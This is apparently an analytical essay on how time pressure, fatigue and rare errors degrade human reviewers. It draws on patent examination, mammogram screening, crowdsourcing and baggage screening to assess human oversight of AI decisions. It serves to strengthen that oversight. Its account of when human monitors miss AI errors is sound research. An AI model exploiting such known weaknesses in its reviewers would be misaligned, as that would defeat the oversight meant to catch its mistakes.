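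Google replied that the raters work for its suppliers, and that their ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work. It added that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms or models, but it did not argue that the timers were long enough.

If hurried raters make random mistakes, some too generous and some too harsh, the mistakes largely cancel out in the average of thousands of ratings. They don't cancel if haste pushes all the raters in the same direction. Suppose 10% of answers contain a factual error and raters on a short timer miss three in ten of those errors. The measured error rate will then settle at 7%, however many raters Google hires. The ratings might still rank two versions of a chatbot correctly, provided that raters miss errors equally often in both. If the newer version makes subtler errors, raters will probably miss more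 of them, and the newer version will appear to have improved more than it has.

The Guardian's account, like the Indian study, relies on workers' testimony and doesn't include measured error rates. Some controlled experiments on other kinds of annotation found that time limits did no harm or even helped.

### Experiments in which a time limit helped

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) observed in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* that punishing every mistake makes annotators slow, so they instead pushed annotators to work so fast that mistakes were inevitable. In one task, workers watched a stream of pictures, each on screen for about a tenth of a second, and pressed a key when they saw a target such as a dog. Several more pictures went by before they could press the key, so a single key press didn't identify the right one.

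The researchers worked out which picture a worker had reacted to by showing the same pictures to several workers in different random orders. If one worker presses the key shortly after pictures of a dog, a chair and a lake, any of the three could be the cause. If another worker presses it shortly after a car, the dog and a tree, only the dog comes shortly before both presses. A statistical model of people's reaction times combined many such imprecise responses into labels. The method was often about ten times as fast as the usual approach of asking several people and taking the majority answer, and it also worked for judging the sentiment or topic of short texts.

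The method's labels were about as precise as conventional ones, but it missed more of the pictures it was meant to find. This trade-off suits someone who needs a million labelled pictures of dogs, because it hardly matters if some dogs are missing, but in a safety check the missed items are the main concern.

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments: The Unexpected Benefits of Limiting the Time to Judge*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic, with various time limits or none, and compared their answers with those of expert assessors. Workers with a limit agreed with the experts more than workers without one, and the best results came at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

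It isn't obvious why a time limit would improve judgement. One plausible explanation is that crowd workers, who do small paid tasks at home, get distracted or switch between windows when nobody hurries them, and a timer keeps them on the page. A first reading may also be nearly enough to judge relevance, with further deliberation adding doubt. Neither explanation suggests that shorter limits are always better. The best limit in this experiment was long by the standards of content moderation, giving workers more time to decide whether a document was on topic than the Indian moderators had to apply changing rules to each item.

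### Why the result doesn't carry over to one reviewer and a rare error

Combining several quick judgements helps when each worker is right more often than not about that kind of item. If five people each have an 80% chance of labelling a picture correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Crowdsourcing attracts employers because they can combine several cheap, careless answers into one that is usually right.

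When errors are rare, the same vote can make things worse. Suppose hurried reviewers each catch 30% of errors. At least three of five will object to a given wrong item only 16% of the time, so the majority catches about half as many errors as a single reviewer would. Reviewers who notice an error are often outvoted by those who didn't look long enough. An organisation could instead stop an item when any one of the five objects, which raises the catch rate to 83%. But if each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of correct items, the group would stop 23% of them. Among 10,000 decisions with 2% wrong, it would catch 166 errors and hold up more than 2,200 correct decisions, which somebody would need time to sort through.

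Five short reviews also catch fewer errors than one long review when the evidence takes a while to understand. On the illustrative time-accuracy curve, a reviewer needs ten seconds before they can notice anything. One person with 60 seconds of effective review time catches 73% of errors. Five people with 12 seconds each catch about 6% apiece, and together only 26% even if one objection is enough to flag an error, because each spends most of the time learning what the case is about. A picture of a dog takes almost no time to understand, so dividing that work among several people reduces accuracy very little.

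All of these calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Workers who see pictures in different orders make different mistakes, but five moderators who are shown the same highlighted word without the conversation it came from are likely to make the same one. Most reviews of AI decisions also have only one reviewer, so if that caseworker or moderator is too hurried to notice an error and approves the item, it takes effect with no other vote to correct it.

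## Do patent examiners and document reviewers approve more when time is short?

Like a reviewer of AI decisions, a patent examiner checks somebody else's claim, in this case an inventor's claim that an invention is new and deserves protection. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allots its examiners a number of hours for each application and reduces it when it promotes them, so the same person does the same job at several speeds.

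Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these reductions to study how having less time affects decisions. Their working paper covers 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. The published version (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) has the same conclusions.

### Why an examiner who finds nothing has to grant

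American law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they show that it doesn't.

Some grounds for rejection require only the application itself, for example that it doesn't describe the invention adequately. The two most common grounds require a search of the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications. To show that an invention isn't new, the examiner has to find one earlier document that covers it. To show that it is obvious, the examiner usually starts from a document that covers part of it, finds others that supply the rest, and argues that a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness rejections take the longest, and 72% of the applications in the study received at least one.

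All of this has to fit into an average of 19 hours, which also cover reading the application, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. Suppose a share q of applications deserve refusal, and an examiner with t hours catches a share P(t) of those by finding and writing up a valid ground. If the examiner never refuses a good application, the grant rate is

$$G(t) = 1 - q \times P(t)$$

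If half of all applications deserve refusal and the examiner catches 80% of them, the grant rate is 60%. If a shorter time allowance lowers the catch rate to 50%, the grant rate rises to 75%. This can happen without the examiner becoming more lenient, in the signal detection sense of shifting the decision threshold. The examiner may simply run out of time before finding grounds for refusal, and without such grounds the patent is granted.

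The quota also gives examiners a reason to grant. An application earns an examiner two "counts" of credit. According to *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019), a thesis whose author worked at the USPTO, an examiner who begins with a rejection gets 1.25 counts then and 0.75 at the next decision or when the applicant gives up. An examiner who grants straight away gets both counts at once, for less work. This is true at every grade, so it can't by itself explain why anyone would grant more after a promotion, but it presumably matters more to someone who is falling behind.

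### Halving the hours

The USPTO sets hours by technology and by the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. Examiners get some of the most time for inventions in artificial intelligence and some of the least for compound tools. The table shows the hours alongside the change in grant rate that Frakes and Wasserman estimated at each grade.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of service |
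|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | | |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

These estimates come from comparing each examiner only with the same examiner at other grades, a method economists call examiner fixed effects. This removes the effect of anything constant about the person, such as a generous temperament. The estimates also account for office-wide changes from year to year. Supervisors assign applications within small groups of examiners more or less at random, so a newly promoted examiner shouldn't suddenly receive better ones.

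Grant rates rose at every step. Frakes and Wasserman put the total increase at 9 to 19 percentage points, in an office that granted 68% of applications overall. The low end comes from the few examiners they could follow from GS-7 to GS-14.

They also estimated that giving everyone GS-7 hours would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 points, to roughly 54%. On those figures, 46 of every 100 applications end without a patent under GS-7 hours and 27 under GS-14 hours. If all those refusals were correct, examiners with half the time let through about two fifths of the bad applications they would have stopped with GS-7 hours. This uses the largest estimate, and the smaller ones imply that fewer got through.

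As one would expect, the share of prior art citations on granted patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points between GS-7 and GS-14, from an average of 55%, and obviousness rejections fell by 4.4 points as a share of all rejections, from an average of 45%. These changes are much smaller than the change in grants. This may be partly because both measures are crude. For example, the data record whether an examiner raised obviousness, but not how strong the argument was or how many claims it covered.

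The table shows the hours examiners were allowed, and nobody recorded how long they actually spent. Some may have worked unpaid evenings, as some content moderators and annotators do to meet their targets. The study therefore measures what happens when an employer tightens a quota, rather than the effect of each lost hour of examination.

### Experience, supervision and sorting

Promotion changes more than the time examiners get, so Frakes and Wasserman spent much of the paper on other possible explanations. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, had found that more experienced examiners cite less prior art and grant more patents. That could mean that examiners become careless with experience, or that the strict ones leave.

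The timing is evidence against carelessness as the cause of higher grant rates. When examiners stay at one grade, their allotted time stays the same while their experience grows, and their grant rate eventually falls. Newly promoted GS-14 examiners had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than they had as new GS-12s, but by their ninth year in the grade it had fallen by about 7 points. Experience seems to make examiners better at constructing rejections, but each promotion takes away some of the time they need to do it. Higher pay is also unlikely to explain the increase, because examiners keep getting raises within a grade, yet their grant rate eventually falls.

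Supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Up to GS-13, a senior colleague has to sign an examiner's decisions. Examiners then earn the right to sign some of them and, at GS-14, all of them. About 13.5 of the 19 points arose before these signing rights changed, but after adjustment for years of service, only 5 of 10.8 points did. The last two promotions reduce both hours and supervision, and the data can't separate their effects.

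Supervisors may also have informally relaxed their scrutiny as examiners were promoted. Frakes and Wasserman reply that an examiner who was shirking would have no reason to cut back most on obviousness rejections, and that the supervision explanation would require supervisors to relax at each promotion and then slowly tighten again. Both replies are persuasive, though scrutiny clearly has some effect. Patent Progress, an advocacy site, reports that grants fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% of decisions while examiners were under special review for signing authority, then rebounded. The USPTO cuts the time allotted per application only after an examiner passes that review, so lack of time can't explain the drop.

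The weakest assumption is that applications are assigned to examiners at random. Righi and Simcoe (2019), in *Patent examiner specialization*, found that examiners' applications are more concentrated by technology than chance would produce, and that the breadth of the claims also differs systematically between examiners. Comparing examiners only with themselves removes lasting differences of this kind, but not a change in the mix of applications when someone is promoted. To look for such a change, Frakes and Wasserman checked the share of applications from large organisations, which examiners cannot influence. It rose by about 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-11 and then stayed flat, so the later promotions are more reliable evidence. Among examiners followed from GS-11 to GS-14, the grant rate rose by 13 percentage points while the hours per application fell by a third.

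The estimates adjusted for experience also depend on examiners who spent several years at a grade. Those who rose quickly may respond differently to losing time.

### Were the extra patents mistakes?

A higher grant rate could be an improvement if junior examiners reject too many applications. To judge the additional patents, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether owners paid the fees to keep them in force. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted by GS-7 examiners, and 42 points less likely after eight.

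The eight-year figure is too large for the paper's explanation to account for. If grants rise from 54% to 73%, about a quarter of the patents GS-14 examiners grant would not have been granted at the lower rate. Even if the owners let all of these lapse, the renewal rate would drop by at most 26 points. Either hurried examiners also produced worse versions of the patents they would have granted anyway, or something else that changes over a career affects renewals. The evidence from citations by later patents is even less clear, because citations rose over the early promotions and fell over the later ones, ending about where they started.

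The paper's conference discussant, writing on the blog Written Description, found the time explanation convincing but left open whether renewals and citations identify good patents. For example, an owner may drop a valid patent because the product failed.

Foreign patent offices provide a better test. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a brief on reforms that Frakes and Wasserman proposed, describes their finding that patents granted by more experienced American examiners were less likely to win protection in Europe and Japan, where patent offices put substantially more resources into each application. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar comparison with slower, better-resourced judgements for AI oversight. The patent comparison is imperfect because the three offices apply different laws, but the second opinion does at least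 concern the decision itself.

Whether examiners should have more time is a separate question, because longer reviews cost money and most patents never matter to anyone. The 2014 paper estimated that giving all examiners the hours allotted at grade GS-7 would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year, and the 2017 brief put the reduction at about 40,000. According to a review in Jotwell, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in litigation and application costs. The estimated savings depend on Frakes and Wasserman's earlier finding that hurried examiners make mistakes, so any doubt about that finding also applies to the savings.

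### Experienced examiners also find legitimate shortcuts

The main challenge to this research comes from people with access to the USPTO's internal data, who argue that earlier researchers misread many of the patents that senior examiners grant at the first decision. Wilson-deGrazia made this argument with two co-authors in a thesis chapter, "Debunking the Myth of the Rubber Stamp Patent", which appears to have become deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021), *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*.

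Some of those grants follow a negotiation, in which the examiner tells the applicant what is wrong and they agree on new wording. The examiner then makes the change, called an examiner's amendment, and grants the patent at once. In one case the examiner replaced "which may include" with "selected from", which narrowed the patent considerably by making an optional ingredient required. A log would record this as an approval at the first attempt, although the examiner had found and fixed an error.

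Across 4.6 million applications, examiners granted about 9% at the first decision. In one of the thesis's preferred comparisons, GS-14 examiners were 3.3 percentage points more likely than GS-9 examiners to grant at that stage. Excluding amended applications reduced the gap to 2 points and eliminated it for the grades in between. The amendments narrowed claims about as much as a formal rejection followed by a correction did.

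This is good evidence that some experienced reviewers become faster without becoming careless, but it explains little of the overall rise in grants. Frakes and Wasserman found that grants rose by roughly 10 to 16 points between GS-9 and GS-14 over the whole examination, and amendments at the first decision could account for only a point or two of that. Wilson-deGrazia acknowledges that the results may not extend beyond the first decision. Even at the first decision, GS-14 examiners still granted more applications unchanged, and the thesis lists shortage of time, the signing rules and a different attitude to risk as possible reasons.

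According to the thesis, longer time allowances might also discourage amendments, which save applicants months of waiting. That is plausible, because examiners with fewer hours gain more from shortcuts, including legitimate ones. Matcham's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* finds that screening is relatively effective, largely because examiners are well motivated. This is compatible with the effect of promotion, since motivated examiners can still run out of time.

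### Examiners' hours today

The time allowances that Frakes and Wasserman studied had barely changed since 1976, apart from an extra two hours per application in 2010. The USPTO later told the Senate that examiners with the least time began receiving more in October 2019, and that it planned further increases a year later.

GS-14 patent examiners still get roughly half as much time as GS-7 examiners. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) gives a range of about 19 to 35 hours for GS-12 examiners, depending on technology. The office divides that by 0.7 for GS-7 and by 1.35 for GS-14, so a GS-7 examiner gets about 27 to 50 hours and a GS-14 examiner about 14 to 26.

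In October 2025 the office also raised the output that counts as satisfactory from 95% of the target to 100%. Under the old standard, examiners could spend about 5% longer on each application than their allowance and still be rated satisfactory. For a GS-14 examiner in the slowest field, that was about an hour and twenty minutes. In *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025), some examiners said they expected quality to slip. Datta and Shinbashi (2026) still described the 100% standard as current in a law firm's note to clients in June 2026.

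The same reform added a check where the research suggests it is most useful. When an examiner has signing authority, a supervisor must now review the first decision on each application before it goes out. The supervisor checks the main claims and any others the examiner has marked as allowable, so a hurried examiner can no longer grant a patent alone at that stage. The rule applies only to first decisions, and supervisors have to find time for the reviews.

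### Lawyers who review documents

In large lawsuits and investigations, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, and teams of lawyers may read hundreds of thousands of files to find them. Managers plan this work in documents per hour. At 50 an hour, the illustrative quota used earlier, a lawyer has 72 seconds per file, which is enough for a short email but not for a contract.

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two new teams re-review a sample of documents from a large review that lawyers had already completed. The teams often disagreed with the original reviewers, and with each other, about which documents were relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, compared people who read every document with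 processes in which software sorted most of the collection under human guidance. On average, the people who read everything missed more of the relevant documents.

Neither study varied how fast the reviewers worked, so neither can show that haste caused the misses. Lawyers may disagree because "relevant" is a vague standard, in which case they would still disagree if they had an hour per document. The studies do show that having a person read every item is a weaker benchmark than courts and clients once assumed. This matters when a safety argument requires an AI system to match human review.

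Smucker and Jethani (2012), in *Time to Judge Relevance as an Indicator of Assessor Error*, studied time as a sign of error rather than a cause. People who judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic took longer, on average, over the judgements they got wrong. Airport screeners also take longer, on average, when they miss a bomb. A manager could use the finding to choose which documents to check again, but not to argue for faster review, since the participants set their own pace.

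There is very little evidence from legal review about the effect of speed itself. There is much more from patent examination, but the employer changed the hours allowed for its own reasons, not as an experiment.

### The decision that needs no argument

A shortage of time can push reviewers toward the quickest decision, which is not always the one the applicant wants. At Cigna, the computer proposed a denial and the doctor only had to sign it, so rushed doctors denied claims. Moderators in India sometimes removed posts when rushed because removing a post was quicker than de-ranking it. In document review, relevant files often need further labels while irrelevant ones need none, which would make "not relevant" the easier answer, but none of these studies tested that.

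In each case, reviewers who are short of time tend towards the decision that doesn't require them to find or explain anything. When a person checks an AI system, that usually means agreeing with it, whether it has proposed a payment, a refusal or a line of code. An organisation can therefore predict which way hurried reviewers will err by checking which decisions its review form lets them make without giving a reason. It should look for hurried mistakes among those decisions.

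The obvious remedy, requiring a reason for approvals as well, would leave reviewers less time to look at the evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, 9,800 were correct and the five reviewers had 200 hours. Writing for ten seconds on each correct approval would take 27 of those hours. Reviewers in a hurry would also soon start pasting in the same sentence.

It may be better to stop counting an item as approved just because the reviewer raised no objection. A reviewer who runs out of time could mark the item "not examined" and leave it undecided, without being penalized under the quota. Work would then pile up, as it does at the USPTO, which had about 550,000 applications waiting for substantive review in 2017 despite its quotas. The backlog would be expensive, but managers could count the items left unreviewed.

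## Does review get worse as a shift goes on?

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a working day goes on, even if their time per item stays the same. A reviewer on a quota of 50 items an hour has 72 seconds for each item all day, but may miss more errors in the evening than in the morning. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the decline in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events.

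### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators should stay on watch. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step a second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. The observer had to report the skips, which made up 1% of its movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

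After the first 30 minutes the observers missed many more skips, and they did not recover during the rest of the watch. A break restored their performance completely. In another version, observers also had to wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance then improved sharply. Exhaustion alone can't explain that improvement, because the message gave them no rest.

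*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, plots results from three early laboratories whose observers had about 30 signals an hour to find. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to a little over 50% within two hours.

### Fast events and remembered standards

The fall is steeper in some tasks than in others. In a 1979 experiment covered by the review, Raja Parasuraman had people listen for targets among sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone within a burst of noise, which they could recognise without remembering earlier sounds. Others heard only tones and listened for slightly louder ones, so they had to remember how loud an ordinary tone was. Detections and false alarms both fell over 45 minutes in every version. But d′, which measures how well someone can tell targets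 from other sounds, fell only when listeners had to rely on memory and the sounds came 30 times a minute.

See and colleagues checked this pattern in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in discrimination between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the random variation in scores. The average drop was 0.73 and the median 0.55. The great majority of conditions showed some loss, so losses were much more common than Parasuraman's experiment suggested. The speed of events mattered most when people compared qualities such as brightness or loudness against a remembered standard. In those tasks, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at five events a minute to about 1.0 at sixty. In some other kinds of task, faster events made no difference or slightly reduced the loss.

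A reviewer of AI decisions with 72 seconds per item sees less than one item a minute, far below the range in which these losses were large. This rate is reassuring only if each item counts as one event. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, which covers radiologists in laboratory sessions, points out that one image contains several regions that are hard to classify, so events may come much faster than images do. The same might be true of a benefits file with thirty figures. The finding about memory is easier to apply. A caseworker who can see the income limit next to the claimant's income doesn't have to remember the limit for eight hours.

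### Depleted, cautious or absent

Researchers disagree about why people detect less over time. One explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, which rest restores. Grier (2003) cites studies in which people reported that watching was a substantial mental burden, although psychologists had long regarded it as tedious but undemanding.

Another explanation is that watchers become more cautious about reporting anything, as Broadbent and Gregory argued in the 1960s. Craig later proposed, based on 30 published studies, that people at first overestimate how often a target will appear, then report fewer targets to match what they find. A third possibility is that people have lapses, when they look away, daydream or doze and so respond to nothing.

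An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by varying how obvious the targets are. If x is the strength of a signal, a simple formula for the chance that the watcher reports it is

$$P(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\Phi\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, c is the threshold for reporting something, σ is the noise in what the watcher perceives, and λ is the share of the time the watcher is absent. σ increases when discrimination gets worse, c increases when the watcher becomes more cautious, and λ increases when the watcher lapses more. In the illustrative table below, the fresh watcher has σ = 1, c = 2 and λ = 0. An obvious signal has a strength of 6, and a faint one has a strength of 2.5.

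| Watcher | Reports obvious signals | Reports faint signals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 100% | 69% | 2% |
| Discriminates less well (σ = 2) | 98% | 60% | 16% |
| More cautious (c = 3) | 100% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Absent a fifth of the time (λ = 0.2) | 80% | 55% | 2% |

A cautious watcher misses most of the faint signals but few of the obvious ones, and raises almost no false alarms. A watcher whose attention has lapsed misses many of the obvious signals.

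McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, fitted curves of this kind to the first and last blocks of a visual task that 99 young adults performed. They found evidence for all three changes, which are lapses, caution and worse discrimination. Later studies support the first two more strongly than the third. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, an online replication, found decisive evidence for lapses, strong evidence for caution and weak evidence for worse discrimination. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from a different task with 553 participants and also pointed to caution and lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the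 vigilance decrement*, attribute the decline in their own task to caution.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many experiments are so easy that people raise hardly any false alarms even at the start. If watchers then become more cautious, they detect less but their false alarms can't fall much, so the standard calculation wrongly shows a decline in discrimination, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. This weakens the meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which measured only discrimination. *The vigilance decrement* accepts the point but considers it unwarranted to conclude that discrimination never declines. I think that is right, because McCarley and Yamani found a decline with a method designed to avoid this error in the calculation.

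The right remedy for an employer depends on why review gets worse. Reviewers whose attention lapses need breaks, or a task that stops while they are absent. If they have instead grown cautious about flagging errors, they may still have plenty of attention and need a reason to expect errors.

### A million mammograms

Breast screening in England allows a much larger test of the vigilance decrement than any laboratory does. Two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If readers get worse during a batch and both read it in the same order, they are at their worst on the same women's mammograms.

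*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested an easy remedy for reader fatigue in a randomized trial of 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. In half of the batches, chosen at random, software showed the two readers the mammograms in opposite orders, so that at least one reader would be fresh for each woman. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, but the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about one per 2,500.

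The remedy could have failed even if individual readers were getting worse, so the researchers also tracked each first reader's performance through the batch. The chance of detecting a cancer was practically the same for the fortieth woman as for the first, but the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Nearly all of the lost recalls must therefore have been false alarms.

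Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, and the trial could not count cancers that both readers missed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by reanalysing the same data in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They joined batches that a reader had examined without a 20-minute pause into sessions of up to 200 women, and added cancers that appeared within three years of screening. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the two-hundredth woman, and average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. Cancer detection did not change significantly, and the researchers conclude that screening programmes should let experts work without a break for as long as they choose.

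The effect on detection is uncertain. The researchers estimate that each additional five women multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8% in the odds, with a margin from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. Over the first 100 women, the estimated fall is about 4%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the researchers contrast with their own, found a 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases, alongside a 19% fall in false recalls. The two estimates for detection are therefore nearly the same, though only the Norwegian one was statistically significant. Both are consistent with readers becoming a little more reluctant to recall women, so that they miss slightly more cancers but raise many fewer false alarms.

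### Why the clinic differs from the clock

Any loss here is far smaller than the drop after half an hour at Mackworth's clock. Radiologists reading test sets in laboratories have shown a decline closer to that drop, so expertise alone can't explain the difference. The 2024 paper suggests several reasons. A skipped step on the clock is gone within a second, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose mind wanders for ten seconds loses only that time. Readers also choose when to rest, and they probably care more about finding a cancer than a volunteer does about spotting a skipped step.

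In most review of AI decisions, as in the clinic, the item waits for the reviewer. But reviewers of AI decisions may object less readily. At the start of a session, the English readers recalled more than five women for every cancer they detected, so they could recall fewer women and lose mainly false alarms. If a reviewer who rejects 1% of items when 2% are wrong starts rejecting fewer, the items they let through as a result will mostly be real errors.

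Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that other work will show the same pattern. The British study of bowel scans by Obaro and colleagues supports this warning, since detection fell over a radiologist's day. Those scans took around 20 minutes each, so reading just a few meant a long session of demanding search.

### Baggage screeners and the 20-minute limit

EU rules let airport security officers look at X-ray images of baggage for at most 20 minutes before they must take a break or switch to another task, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes*, describe the limit as a precaution without clear evidence behind it. They tested it in a 60-minute simulation in which one group of professional screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and another worked straight through.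 They found no fall in performance over the hour in either group.

Sterchi (2023), in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-ray Image Screening*, reports that people who screened X-ray images without breaks had a small but statistically significant increase in distress. An hour-long simulation may understate the effects of screening every day, when threats are almost never real.

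Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study that was closer to ordinary work. It compared screeners at an international airport who worked for 20 minutes with others who could continue for up to an hour and stop when they liked. Both groups detected the same share of the threat images that software had inserted among the bags. But detection declined over time when bags arrived quickly. Fast arrivals are the condition most like a quota, because a reviewer who has to keep up with a queue can't slow down for a hard item or make up for a lapse. The study had only 22 screeners, too few to establish the pace at which this decline begins.

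### Late hours and night shifts

The number of hours worked, as well as the time since the last break, can wear people down. To find out whether radiologists are more error-prone in the tenth hour of a shift than in the second, a researcher has to divide the errors in each hour by the scans read in it. Hanna and colleagues compared shifts with and without an error, which isn't enough, because long or busy shifts give radiologists more chances to make one.

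Dividing by the number of scans leaves another problem, because only long shifts have a tenth hour. If hospitals use long shifts mainly at weekends or when they are short of staff, the late hours in the data will contain more of those difficult days. The fairest comparison is between the same radiologist's early and late hours in shifts of the same length.

Even more factors complicate a comparison of error rates by day and night. Night patients may be sicker, there may be fewer colleagues to ask, and the radiologist may not have slept. *The vigilance decrement* describes a test in which people press a button as soon as a timer appears. People who have lost about four hours of sleep do noticeably worse, even when the test lasts only three minutes. That is too short for the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found, so ten-minute breaks would probably do little for a reviewer who is short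 of sleep. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that fatigue may affect recalls differently in more and less experienced radiologists.

### When errors become rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been working. Experiments on this prevalence effect, many by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, vary how often the images people search contain a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarizes the results. When 2% of images contain a target, people find a smaller share of the targets than when 50% do. They demand more evidence before reporting a target, so they raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects before giving up and answer "nothing there" more quickly.

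The readers in English screening changed in much the same way over a session, becoming faster and stricter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore suggest that one model might explain both effects, in which people adjust to how seldom they find anything. I find this plausible but incomplete, because a reader who sees thousands of mammograms a year already knows that cancer is rare, yet still recalls more women at the start of each session.

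Because of the prevalence effect, human reviewers can catch a smaller share of an AI's errors after the AI improves. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so 60 get through. A better version makes only 20 errors. An analyst who assumes the same catch rate will expect six to get through, but if reviewers now catch only half, ten will. The AI and reviewers together are still much safer than before.

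In an extreme case the gain can disappear. If the new version halves the error rate to 1% and the catch rate falls to 30%, 70 errors get through instead of 60. I know of no evidence that catch rates fall that fast over such a small change. But a reviewer with 400 items a day would see eight errors at a 2% error rate and fewer than one at 0.2%, and might then stop expecting any. The remaining errors may also be subtler, which would lower the catch rate further.

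### Sessions, breaks and planted errors for reviewers of AI

For self-paced work on items that stay on the screen, the best evidence suggests that reviewers can work for an hour or more without a large drop in performance, and that choosing their own breaks helps. The case for short sessions is stronger where a queue sets the pace, or where a person watches an AI agent act in real time and can't go back to what they missed. Watching an agent this way is much more like Mackworth's clock test than like reading mammograms. The evidence therefore doesn't support a universal 20-minute limit for people who review AI decisions.

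Breaks can do harm if the quota stays the same. With a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, a reviewer works 40 minutes in each hour. At a quota of 50 items an hour, the time per item falls from 72 seconds to 48. After 20 seconds of overhead, the time left for the evidence falls from 52 seconds to 28. On the illustrative time-accuracy curve, the catch rate drops from 68% to 41%. This loss is larger than the vigilance decrement in any of the studies of real work described here, so an employer who adds breaks also has to lower the quota.

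Because real threats are rare, airports use software that projects pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto the X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they found them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* gives two reasons why this could help: screeners see threats more often, and they get feedback that real threats almost never provide. An organisation that already plants errors to measure the catch rate could also use them to show reviewers errors more often and tell them whether they caught each one.

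The time needed to check planted errors depends on how common errors need to be. In a queue of 10,000 decisions with 20 real errors, 184 planted ones would raise the share of wrong items to 2%. Checking them at 72 seconds each would add less than four hours to the reviewers' 200. But 2% still counts as low prevalence in the experiments. Raising the share to 10% would take about 1,090 planted errors and 22 hours, and reviewers who expect more errors will also stop more correct decisions. Nobody seems to have established at what point in that range the catch rate for AI errors recovers. Planted errors also need to resemble the system's real mistakes, or reviewers will get good at finding the planted kind.

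## Do legal limits on daily volume protect quality?

Breaks and planted errors help only if reviewers have enough time for each item, and employers trying to cut costs may not give them that time. In cytology, the study of cells under a microscope, American law has capped the number of slides one person may examine in a day since the late 1980s. Regulators have had to work out how to count a slide, who keeps the records and what to do when a machine does part of the search.

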